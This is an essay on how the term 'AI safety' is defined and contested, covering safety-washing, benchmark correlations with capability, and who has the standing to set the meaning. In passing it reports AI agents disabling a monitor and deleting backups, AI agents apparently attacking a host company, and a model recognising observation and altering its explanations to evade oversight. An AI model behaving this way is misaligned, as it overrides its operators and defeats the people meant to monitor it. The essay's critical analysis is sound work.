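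The best argument against relying on moderation is that a model can pass every content test and still act dangerously. The agent that switched off a monitor and deleted its company's backups did not need to write anything offensive. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its own AI agents had probably carried out an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

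The discussion below Christiano's post includes a more relevant kind of test. A participant asked how anyone could judge whether GPT-4, then new, might kill everyone. The reply was to find out whether it could take over if it tried, and then to look for reasons its training might lead it to try. Another reply was that a takeover is most plausible when people use a model as an agent, with a computer running its text as commands. A command to copy a file contains no hate speech, but it can be dangerous depending on what the file is and where the copy goes.

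A defender of content tests could answer that these tests often include requests for help with hacking, and that a model that refuses them may be less likely to hack on its own initiative. This is plausible and testable. But refusing a stranger's request is different from giving up a shortcut that would help the model finish its own task. The moderator can fairly say that her filter prevents some harm, but she would need other evidence before giving the chatbot access to the company's servers.

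### How "safety" came to suggest censorship

Christiano sees another danger in treating moderation as a success for alignment. If companies use alignment techniques to make their systems extremely cautious, people frustrated by this may conclude that alignment just means "making AI systems inoffensive". They might then oppose work that could save their lives. The researcher Stephen Casper agrees, but he rejects the idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on present systems.

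Some readers of Christiano's post had already drawn that conclusion. One complained that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Another replied that honesty and helpfulness each mattered more than political correctness in the alignment work on ChatGPT. A third reader said that people became more interested in training their own models after Stability AI, which makes image generators, removed sexual images from the training data for one of its models. The reader knew of somebody who had bought an expensive machine to do this. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a strict filter could drive some users to systems with no filter.

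Christiano answers by separating the technique from the policy. If alignment works, each developer can decide whether its chatbot writes sexual content or comments on politics, customers can choose between chatbots, and governments can set limits. As an alignment researcher, he takes no side on these decisions. He wants only one rule, that nobody should deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone. On this view, the novelist should blame the company's policy rather than alignment. A reader suggested that OpenAI tell users that ChatGPT is aligned with the raters OpenAI selected, so that users would know whom to be angry with.

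The separation is clear in theory but may not reassure people who distrust the developers. Another reader pointed out that if only a few large companies can build competitive systems, and all of them are too cautious for many users, it is reasonable to worry about a technique that gives those companies more control.

Other critics went further and described safety work as censorship. Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, reports on an essay by Andreessen, a venture capitalist. Andreessen wrote that the debate about limits on AI reminded him of earlier debates about moderating social media. He thought that in both cases a small group was trying to impose its politics on everyone else. He accepted that any platform has to restrict some speech, such as incitement to violence, but argued that each restriction leads to demands for more. Gordon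 notes that Andreessen gave no specific example of censorship going too far in AI.

Four months later, Andreessen published another manifesto that listed "bad ideas" he considered enemies of technology and life. The list included both "existential risk" and "trust and safety", as Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) shows.

In early 2024, Google's Gemini model gave critics a vivid example when it produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black. Albergotti reports that advocates of AI safety, a term that by then covered such pictures, worried about the damage to their movement. By December, Andreessen was calling AI a "censorship machine". According to MRC Free Speech America (2024), which campaigns against what it considers censorship, he also claimed that companies had brought in social media censors to work on AI, and that names such as "trust and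 safety" disguised what they did.

Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of work overlapped within companies. Albergotti mentions that Google moved 90 per cent of an AI ethics group into its trust and safety team. But in that case AI specialists joined the moderators, whereas Andreessen had claimed the reverse, and a reorganisation does not show anyone's political motives.

Krueger thinks critics linked AI safety with "wokeness" in order to dismiss other concerns. He adds that this was easier because racial and gender bias were among the main targets of early safety work on language models. The documents partly support him, since Xu and colleagues listed gender-neutral language as a safety strategy in 2020, but they do not show that anyone confused AI safety with "wokeness" on purpose. Krueger also says that later studies found models biased against conservatives, which would give both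 sides of American politics a reason to care about bias.

The shared word probably explains only part of the hostility. Andreessen's list of enemies also included "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management", so he would probably have objected to limits on AI under any name. Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of moderation, told Albergotti that preventing human extinction is obviously different from deciding how many women in headscarves appear in generated pictures of car mechanics. He thinks people who care about diversity benefit from confusing the two. If companies stopped calling moderation "safety", they would answer Solana's complaint, but Andreessen would still object to the moderation.

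## Whether a broad meaning makes safety-washing easier

Mike Solana suspected that some people benefit when the public confuses preventing extinction with adjusting a chatbot's pictures. People who worry about extinction often suspect companies of profiting from the same confusion. A company that filters insults can say it has made AI safer, and listeners may think it has addressed the gravest dangers. Critics call this safety-washing, which means presenting a product, company or research project as contributing more to safety than it does.

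### What counts as safety-washing

Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" in *Safetywashing*, a 2022 online forum post, by analogy with "greenwashing". His example of greenwashing is a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron. According to a book he cites, Chevron spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl adds that the book is hostile to Chevron and could be misleading.

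Greenwashing can do some good. Scholl guesses that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels help the environment slightly, and that some of the people who put them up really care. But he suspects hotels would care less about wasting water if it were cheaper. Real safety work can also be part of safety-washing, if somebody exaggerates what the work achieves. Scholl's AI example is a company that planned to train models to operate every kind of software through its programming interface, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He thought the plan would probably make advanced AI more dangerous, although he had only read the company's website.

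Scholl had searched for the word and found little. A commenter replied that "safety-washing" was already familiar to people working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly from conversations on Twitter and perhaps Slack. This is only one person's recollection, but the word is an obvious variation on "greenwashing", so several people may have invented it independently.

A company can safety-wash by presenting whichever approach to safety suits its business as the whole subject, or by saying "safety" when it means that its chatbot is polite and unbiased. It can also set up a safety team, introduce the team to journalists and then ignore its advice. Even if the team's research is excellent, the company misleads people if it suggests that the research affects what it releases.

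People disagree about whether safety-washing has to be deliberate. Some apply the term to sincere research whose mistakes happen to suit the researcher's employer. For example, an AI company employee might honestly conclude, year after year, that the next model is safe enough to release, partly because the value of her shares depends on it. Others find it insulting to accuse her of safety-washing, and one suggestion was to call such cases "accidental". Critics replied that outsiders can't check her state of mind, and that she may deserve blame even if she has convinced herself, like a scientist who lends respectability to a tobacco company. It seems best to separate whether the public has a false impression, which depends on what the company said and did, from whether anyone is to blame, which depends on what its staff knew or should have known.

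An accusation of safety-washing also depends on a view of what safety is. Critics can compare a company's green claims with its carbon emissions, but there is no equivalent measure for AI safety. Suppose an engineer thinks the arguments about extinction are flimsy, so she works on stopping chatbots from insulting people and calls this AI safety. Someone who holds the Catastrophic Conception might accuse her of safety-washing. Under the Safety Conception, which covers every harm from AI, her description is accurate. She would mislead people only if she implied that her work also made extinction less likely.

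### The argument from breadth

The case against a broad meaning of "AI safety" goes roughly as follows:

1. "AI safety" covers many kinds of work, from filtering insults to preventing human extinction.
2. When the public hears that a company works on safety, it gives the company credit for addressing the gravest of these dangers.
3. Some of the less important work is cheap, or pays for itself because customers want it.
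4. A company can therefore do only that work and receive credit it has not earned.

"AI safety" is clearly a broad term, but a broad term need not mislead anyone. Most people know the main branches of "health", which is just as broad, but fewer know those of AI safety.

It is harder to show that the public credits a company with preventing catastrophes when it calls content filtering "safety." A researcher could test this by showing two groups the same company announcement, with the word "safety" in one version and "content filtering" in the other, and asking how well the company protects people from a catastrophe. Without such a test, the claim is a guess about what listeners think. Some listeners make the opposite mistake. Critics such as Marc Andreessen associate AI safety with censorship, so their opinion of content filtering also shapes their view of work to prevent catastrophes.

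The claim about cost is only partly right. Filtering takes a lot of labour, as the labelling of replies for LaMDA shows. But a chatbot that insults people loses customers, so a company would do much of this work anyway, just as a hotel has its own reason to ask guests to reuse towels, because it saves on laundry. Some work on more serious dangers also pays for itself, since few businesses would buy an agent that deletes their backups. How much credit a company deserves therefore depends partly on whether it would have done the work without any credit, and the seriousness of the harm is not enough to determine that.

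The argument is convincing when someone says only "safety" and listeners don't know what the word covers. It is much weaker against people who define the word broadly and then say which part they mean.

### When a more capable model looks safer

A company can also safety-wash by presenting a general improvement in its models as an improvement in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, investigated how easily this could happen. In *Safetywashing*, which shares its title with Scholl's post, they asked whether safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as benchmarks for general ability.

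They began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled each test so that its results had the same average and spread as the others. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its total on that combination:

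$$\text{score}_i = w_1z_{i1} + w_2z_{i2} + \dots + w_{12}z_{i12}$$

where z<sub>ij</sub> is the rescaled result of model i on test j, and w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of that test. This single score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and a much smaller Qwen model scored −7.56.

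Finally, Ren and colleagues ran the models on safety benchmarks, reversing some scores so that higher always meant safer, and compared the safety ranking with the capability ranking. Their measure, the Spearman correlation, is 100 per cent if the rankings are identical and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of four models differed only in the order of the top two, the correlation would be 80 per cent.

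| Benchmark | What counts as doing well | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages, a task used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
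| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks that people have written | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating whatever answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge that could help with a biological weapon | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two tests of ability was 67.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40 per cent low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model. Greater ability does not make a model safer in every way, however. Some correlations were negative because the more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help with weapons.

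BBQ, a test of bias, shows that the choice of measure matters. Some of its questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so a model reveals a stereotype if it guesses. Scores on these questions had a correlation of −37.3 per cent with capability. Other questions, included mainly for comparison, give the answer in the text, and scores on these had a correlation of 76.8 per cent. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the second kind as a measure of safety. This is a fairly clear case of a company using a reading test as evidence of fairness, although it could have been a mistake.

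Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, gives another example. Suppose model A is 60 per cent confident in every answer and gets 60 per cent right. Model B is 90 per cent confident and gets 80 per cent right. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident. A common measure called the Brier score, on which lower is better, adds the squared error in confidence to a term that shrinks as answers become more reliably right. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the scores are:

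$$\text{A: } (0.6-0.6)^2 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$$

$$\text{B: } (0.9-0.8)^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.17$$

B gets the better score because it answers more questions correctly, even though its confidence matches its accuracy less closely. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with the Brier score, but only 20.1 per cent with a measure of the error in confidence alone.

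They recommend that anyone who creates a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability and try to keep that correlation low. They also say developers should not claim to have improved safety unless they have improved it more than general progress would have. They blame safety-washing partly on public relations, but also on researchers who describe ordinary work as safety work to win grants, and on a habit of labeling anything a well-known safety team produces as safety research.

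Along with these recommendations, Ren and colleagues define AI safety for machine learning research as a set of goals that researchers can distinguish, by measurement, from general progress in capability. This conflicts with the Safety Conception. If a team taught a medical model more pharmacology so that it would stop recommending lethal doses, Harding and Kirk-Giannini would call this safety research because of its aim. Ren and colleagues probably would not, because ordinary progress would be likely to bring the same improvement. That is a good reason to spend scarce safety money elsewhere, but a problem that ordinary progress will eventually solve is still a safety problem in the meantime.

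### What a high correlation does not prove

A benchmark can be useful, and the improvement it measures can be real, even when the correlation is high. The medical model would kill fewer patients, whatever the cause. A correlation across models also does not show why a particular model improved. Rich developers may be able to afford both more powerful models and more safety work, so the two scores could rise together even if neither caused the other.

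Rankings also don't measure how safe any of the models are. If three models, from least to most capable, protect a patient's records in 2, 3 and 4 per cent of attacks, the correlation with capability is 100 per cent, but all three are dangerous. Waiting for a slightly more capable model would hardly help. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at how steeply safety scores rise with capability.

A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, as they acknowledge. A benchmark that assigned scores by tossing coins would have a correlation close to zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, explains that whether a test measures what it claims to measure involves several questions, including whether it covers the whole subject, agrees with similar tests, and predicts what a model will do in use. A correlation with capability bears on only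 some of these questions.

Ren and colleagues' check also cannot detect the kind of safety-washing that the argument from breadth describes. A test of whether a chatbot refuses to write insults might have nothing to do with general ability, so it would pass. A company could still use a good result on that test to suggest that it had reduced the risk of losing control of AI.

### Later tests of safety benchmarks

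Ren and colleagues tested models that were current in 2024, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, so their figures may not hold for newer ones. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that had technical problems or barely separated the models, and reached a partly similar conclusion from the rest. Models' rankings on several kinds of safety benchmark, including ethics and bias, were more closely related to their rankings on ability tests than to each other. The pattern was much the same for models released before and after October 2024.

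BBQ's accuracy score also still does not distinguish bias from poor reasoning. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that the score tracked tests of reasoning more closely than it tracked other tests of bias. They add that it is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

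Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks on the same subject, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often ranked models differently, with correlations near or below zero. The format of a test, such as whether another AI graded the answers, predicted agreement better than its subject did. They do not conclude that the tests are bad, because a subject like bias may have several parts that need not correlate. But if ten tests all claim to measure safety and rank models differently, a company can report only the two on which it did best without falsifying any results.

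Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of agents at work and label each as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels everything unsafe gets

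$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.69$$

without reading a word. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored less than this, although they could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

The link with capability also depended on the measure. Across 20 models, R-Judge's F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 on the first nine models Wang and colleagues tested. Similarly, a trade-off between R-Judge and a benchmark called AgentHarm appeared with seven models but vanished with 18. Ren and colleagues tested more models, 26 in all, but some of their figures could shift in the same way.

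Wang and colleagues' clearest finding is that one agent-safety score can't replace another. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and records how much of each it completes. Of the 18 models tested on all three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B scored safest on AgentHarm, but it recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a crime as safe, so an incompetent model can look safe. TruthfulQA has the opposite problem, because a more knowledgeable model looks safer on it.

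### How a narrow meaning can help a company

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that narrow definitions make safety-washing easier. If safety covers only catastrophe from future systems, developers can talk about safety while resisting effective rules on what they sell now. They cite a June 2023 report in TIME by Perrigo that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI regulation. They also think that the Engineering Conception would let a developer claim to be committed to safety while ignoring research that is critical to safety but isn't engineering.

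This is a real danger, because claims about preventing a distant catastrophe are easy to make and hard to check. But a single report of lobbying doesn't show that the narrow meaning caused the problem. A company that defined safety broadly could also lobby against a law, perhaps by pointing to its work on hate speech.

Safety warnings may also help a company limit competition. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI supports a push in the US Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips, as cheaper Chinese models threaten OpenAI's business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the site that he thought many of the views about AI safety were "very genuinely held", but that the companies were commercially vulnerable. A sincere warning can also be profitable, so profit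 alone does not make it safety-washing. The better test is whether the company also supports safety rules that would cost it money.

A company can safety-wash under either meaning. A broad one lets it take credit for major work when it has done only minor work, while a narrow one lets it talk about a major danger and treat present harms as someone else's concern.

### Three disputes from 2026

Recent accusations against AI companies are mostly about broken promises and loopholes, which are possible under any definition.

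In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to stop training and refuse to release a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* describes the old commitment as central to the company's image. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors continued. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Futurism calls this justification spurious because Anthropic could still have led by example.

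Anthropic announced the change and gave reasons, so the change was not safety-washing, even if it was a bad decision. It would be safety-washing if the company kept benefiting from the old promise among people who did not know it was gone. The Center for AI Safety made a similar charge in "MisAnthropic," a statement released in November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the Center accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from its commitments. The Center also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, despite publicly supporting stronger oversight. Judging that allegation would require comparing the changes Anthropic asked for with the original bills, since a company can support regulation in general and honestly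 object to a particular clause.

The statement's backers include people who want AI development to slow down and others who want it to speed up. They are unlikely to agree on what "safe" means, but they could make the same accusation because they were comparing the company with its own earlier promises. A critic can therefore identify some safety-washing without defining safety, provided the company has promised something specific.

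The other dispute was between Anthropic and OpenAI. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to expand a contract with the US Department of Defense without written assurances against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI then announced its own agreement with the department, which it said prohibited both. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls OpenAI's US agreement 'safety theatre'*, Amodei told his staff in a memo that OpenAI had accepted elastic wording about "all lawful purposes", which could permit more if the law changed. OpenAI pointed to its technical safeguards, including a rule that its models would run only in the cloud. After a backlash it added clearer language on surveillance. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" but defended the agreement as an attempt to calm the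 conflict.

Amodei was a rival who had just lost the business, so his description needs independent support. The later amendment suggests that the original wording was at least unclear. But it was unclear about what the contract permitted, and a narrower definition of "AI safety" would not have clarified that.

Vague wording may also protect companies in court. American investors and agencies have begun to sue companies for "AI washing", or exaggerating what their AI can do. Mondaq's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* describes a case that a federal court in California dismissed, partly because some of the company's statements were too vague or general to give investors a specific impression. Those statements were about a software company's abilities and prospects, so a court might treat claims about safety differently. If a court took the same approach to safety claims, saying "our AI is safe"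 would be less legally risky than saying "our agent exceeded its permissions in 3 per cent of tests", even though the second claim is far more useful.

### One score or several

An invented example shows how a broad safety score can mislead even when all its numbers are correct. A company tests its chatbot on 100 items. In 80 of them, testers try to get it to produce offensive content. In the other 20, it works as an agent and has a chance to do something its user has not authorised. The company then trains a new version.

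| | Items | Failures, old version | Failures, new version | Score, old version | Score, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive content | 80 | 40 | 8 | 50% | 90% |
| Unauthorised actions | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Whole test | 100 | 50 | 18 | 50% | 82% |

The company truthfully announces that its safety score has risen from 50 to 82 per cent, but the new version is just as likely as the old one to exceed its authority. The score could easily mislead a customer who wants an agent to handle her bank account. The increase is so large mainly because four-fifths of the items are about offensive content. If the two parts counted equally, the score would have risen to only 70 per cent.

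The company could also weight failures by severity. If one unauthorised action is as bad as ten offensive replies, the total harm falls by 23 per cent, from 140 units to 108, while the number of failures falls by 64 per cent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, found that scoring by severity is rare. Severity scoring would not remove the disagreement, because the moderator and the researcher would choose different weights.

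A company that adopted a narrow definition might report only the unauthorised actions. Its score would stay at 50 per cent, and readers would not learn that the new version avoids 32 offensive replies. That would be unfair to the moderator's team, whose work may matter a great deal to a teenager who uses the chatbot daily.

Narrow reporting could also flatter the company. Suppose the next version cuts the unauthorised actions from ten to two, but its offensive replies go back up from eight to 40. The narrow score rises from 50 to 90 per cent, while the score on the whole test falls from 82 to 58 per cent. If the company counted only unauthorised actions as safety, it could announce its best result ever even though its chatbot gave five times as many offensive replies as before.

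Publishing the parts separately avoids both problems. The moderator and the researcher can each read the row they need without agreeing on which should be called "safety". The novelist might reasonably ask for another row showing how often the chatbot refuses harmless requests, because Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones.

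OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, show why the rows matter. Tom's Hardware reports that in one of the company's tests of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes was 3.4 per cent, down from 18.8 per cent for an earlier model. But Astra's written reasoning was also harder to monitor. In tests of whether it could evade oversight, it began to recognise that it was being observed and changed its explanations accordingly. OpenAI disclosed both findings, adding that Astra still struggled to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. A reader who saw only one of these findings could miss either a large improvement in the model's behaviour or the greater difficulty of monitoring it.

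Separate figures have their own weaknesses. With only 20 items, ten failures are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent, so the company can't be confident that the rate of unauthorised actions hasn't changed. Readers may also ignore a long table and remember the headline. Wang and colleagues recommend that every safety score come with a statement of what it measures, how the tester calculated it and which models took part. This would help, though busy customers may not read the statement either.

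For claims that rest on tests, reporting results separately for each category probably does more to prevent safety-washing than any definition of "AI safety". The definition still matters because it affects which results a company has to report. Under a narrow definition, a company can leave out results on offensive content and truthfully say it has published all its safety results. A broad definition makes that omission harder to defend, but only if someone outside the company can insist on seeing the missing results.

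## Who has the standing to fix the meaning

An outsider who tells a company to publish its results on offensive content as safety results is claiming a say in what "safety" covers. She might base that claim on her ability to embarrass the company in the newspapers, her 20 years of studying the subject, or her appointment by parliament to inspect the company. Of these, only the appointment clearly obliges the company to use the word her way even if it disagrees.

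Her replies appeal to power, expertise and standing. A company that shows millions of users a "Safety settings" button has the power to change how people use the word, whether or not anyone agrees with its choice. Expertise is the ability to define a word well, which a safety engineer may have even if no chatbot user reads her definition. Standing is a legitimate claim to set the meaning for others, including those who would prefer a different one. The International Astronomical Union had expertise about planets and standing among astronomers, but its power was more limited, since popular usage was slow to follow its vote.

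### Arguing about a word by using it

People seldom say when they are proposing a meaning for a word. A head of moderation might say, "The chatbot is safer now," and a researcher might reply, "No, it isn't." Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call an exchange like this a metalinguistic negotiation if the speakers mean different things by a word and each uses it to advocate for their own meaning.

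Plunkett and Sundell developed the idea in reply to the philosopher R. M. Hare. In his example, whose stereotypes they reject, a missionary calls people good if they are gentle, while the islanders he visits call people good if they are bold and collect many scalps. Hare concluded that the missionary and the islanders must mean the same thing by "good", because they plainly disagree and would otherwise be talking past each other. Plunkett and Sundell answer that people can mean different things by a word and still disagree about how to use it. How to use "good" matters a lot because people use the word to decide whom to admire and imitate.

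If Plunkett and Sundell are right, the moderator and the researcher can have a worthwhile argument without sharing a concept of safety. Bosworth's doubts about whether rival conceptions have anything in common would then be less serious than they seemed. Plunkett and Sundell claim only that their explanation is always a strong candidate for disputes about values, not that every such dispute works this way.

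Marques's *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* objects that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. In AI safety, for example, two editors of a technical glossary might argue over whether "safety" should include security just to keep the entries consistent, with no values at stake. The moderator and the researcher would still disagree about the company's budget if they gave up the word. Winning the argument over the word therefore doesn't show that the winner's priorities are right, but it is still useful because the word already appears in budgets, laws and job titles.

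A tacit negotiation is also unfair to people who don't notice it. A customer who hears that a chatbot is "safer" cannot object to a definition if he doesn't realise anyone has proposed one.

### Why anyone should accept a new concept

Anyone who openly proposes a definition has to explain why others should adopt it. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, calls this the authority problem. He borrows the philosopher Adrian Moore's example of a person who understands the concept of the Sabbath, including what it forbids, but does not keep it. Similarly, a contractor can learn which replies a company calls unsafe, and label thousands of them correctly, without believing that the label identifies anything worth worrying about. Queloz asks what would give someone like her a reason to think in those terms herself.

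People often defend a new concept by saying it is more precise or more consistent than the old one. Queloz accepts this defence in subjects such as logic, where people already want precision. Elsewhere, he says, it may be beside the point, and he cites Wittgenstein's remark that someone who asks for a bread knife will not thank you for a razor blade because it is sharper. Ren and colleagues' definition of AI safety covers only goals that researchers can measure separately from general ability. That precision helps people who design benchmarks, but a patient who relies on a medical model may have no use for it.

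A tidy definition can hide a conflict between things people care about. Ronald Dworkin wanted to define liberty so that it could never conflict with equality. Bernard Williams replied that people care about liberty largely because they don't want to be in someone else's power, and that redefining the word doesn't change that concern. Queloz agrees, and thinks our concepts of liberty and equality should conflict because our concerns do. A company could make a similar mistake by defining "safe" so that a less toxic model is always a safer one. If its method for reducing toxicity also made the model more biased against a minority, the company would still have to call the new model safer. Members of that minority would be worse off, and the definition would make it harder for them to point this out.

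Queloz proposes that a concept has authority for people if it serves concerns they already have. This supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, since nearly everyone wants AI to do less harm. But the definition has less authority for someone who is mostly concerned about who controls AI, even when the AI harms nobody.

Authority in this sense is different from standing. A stranger might suggest such a good definition of safety that everyone has reason to adopt it, but he would have no right to make them. Conversely, a cyclist who thinks the legal definition of "vehicle" is silly still has to obey a sign that bans vehicles. Being able to produce better results doesn't give someone the right to impose a change either. Your neighbour may know a better way to arrange your kitchen, but that doesn't entitle him to come in and rearrange it.

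### The community that made the term popular

The people who did most to make AI safety a recognised field could claim the right to define it. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues call them an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of the ways this community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

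In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed describes how the work began. In 2022 she and four colleagues at Princeton set out to find out who was working on AI safety. They started with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed also interviewed people in the field. The group also used 80,000 Hours, a careers website that ranks causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are. It had presented AI safety as neglected.

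Ahmed and colleagues found that the community is based on three sets of ideas, which are effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future; and the study of existential risk. They also found that the community's activities reinforce one another, and they illustrate this with a hypothetical student. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads papers on the community's forums about how to make such models safer. People like her bring the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

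*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct for the field, highlights some of the study's less flattering findings: the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, has a large influence on policy for its size, and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture.

The study is good evidence about how one community came to use the phrase "AI safety", but weaker evidence about everyone who uses it. A search that starts with a fund committed to effective altruism is likely to find people who share its concerns, and the paper says it does not explore other communities in depth. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started from academic databases and found that hardly any of the papers they classified as AI safety dealt with extinction. Ahmed also openly criticizes the community, although she describes most of her interviewees as very earnest and says not all of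 them identify as effective altruists.

These people have a claim. They worked on the subject when most AI researchers thought it was silly, and someone who has spent ten years turning "AI safety" into an occupation can fairly complain if a bank uses the phrase for routine quality control. But engineers were using the word "safety" long before them, and if Krueger is right, its respectability was part of the attraction. Ahmed points out that researchers were studying biased hiring software and wrongful arrests caused by face recognition for years before any community called itself "AI safety". A group that adopts a common word for its good reputation is poorly placed to object when others use it in its ordinary sense.

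In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) repeats a suggestion from the Ahmed study, then unpublished, that AI safety might be a community instead of a concept. If so, "AI safety" is a bit like the name of a political party. Democratic Party members can decide who belongs and what the party campaigns for, but this gives them no special right to say what is democratic. Likewise, the AI safety community could decide what its forums and prizes are for, but that would not settle whether a biased loan system is safe. The community has a much stronger claim to define "existential safety", a term its members popularised for their own concerns.

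The proposed code would require researchers to share their work publicly and disclose the results of adversarial tests, so that outsiders could challenge the community's claims. This would help outsiders who think a forecast is wrong, but do little for those who object to what the community chooses to forecast.

### Technical experts and standards bodies

Experts in safety engineering had carefully defined "safety" before the dispute about AI began. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish a guide for standards writers that defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which is very close to Habli's definition. The guide also discourages using "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives, because readers may think they promise that there is no risk. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

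Definitions in technical standards can gain legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements if it follows the official European standards that cover them. The legislature in effect shares its standing with the committees that write those standards. But sending staff to years of committee meetings is expensive, so a large technology company can take part much more easily than a tenants' association.

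The main difficulty for experts is the word "tolerable", because what people should put up with is, as Habli says, a social matter, not a technical one. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger make this point in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, written before the 2023 Bletchley summit, when the British government was hiring technical AI experts "at start-up speed". One of the summit's aims was to stop people from using AI to cause "significant harm", and they ask which technical experts can judge what makes a harm to you significant.

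They give two examples of narrow expertise going wrong. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, so women died in crashes at much higher rates. The makers of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin, did not ensure that they were accurate for patients with darker skin, so during the Covid pandemic the devices often missed dangerously low oxygen levels in those patients.

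Both examples are convincing, but they mainly show that the experts lacked relevant facts. Engineers could have corrected the seat belts by testing them on female bodies, without giving up any control over the meaning of "safe". Vallor and Luger recommend wider expertise, from social scientists, lawyers, philosophers and designers. But they also ask whether we would trade justice or civil liberty for safety, which is harder for any expert to answer, because even a committee that included philosophers would have no right to make that trade for everyone else.

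The same problem arises for a well-known article that the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson published in *Science* in 2023. In the opening of the abstract, which appears on the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?* page, they observe that governments and companies were putting money into AI safety while its research priorities were still being set. Britain had just invested £100 million in a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Lazar and Nelson argue that the field's mainly technical agenda is inadequate. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar says they want "sociotechnical" safety research, which studies an AI system's risks in the context of the people and institutions around it.

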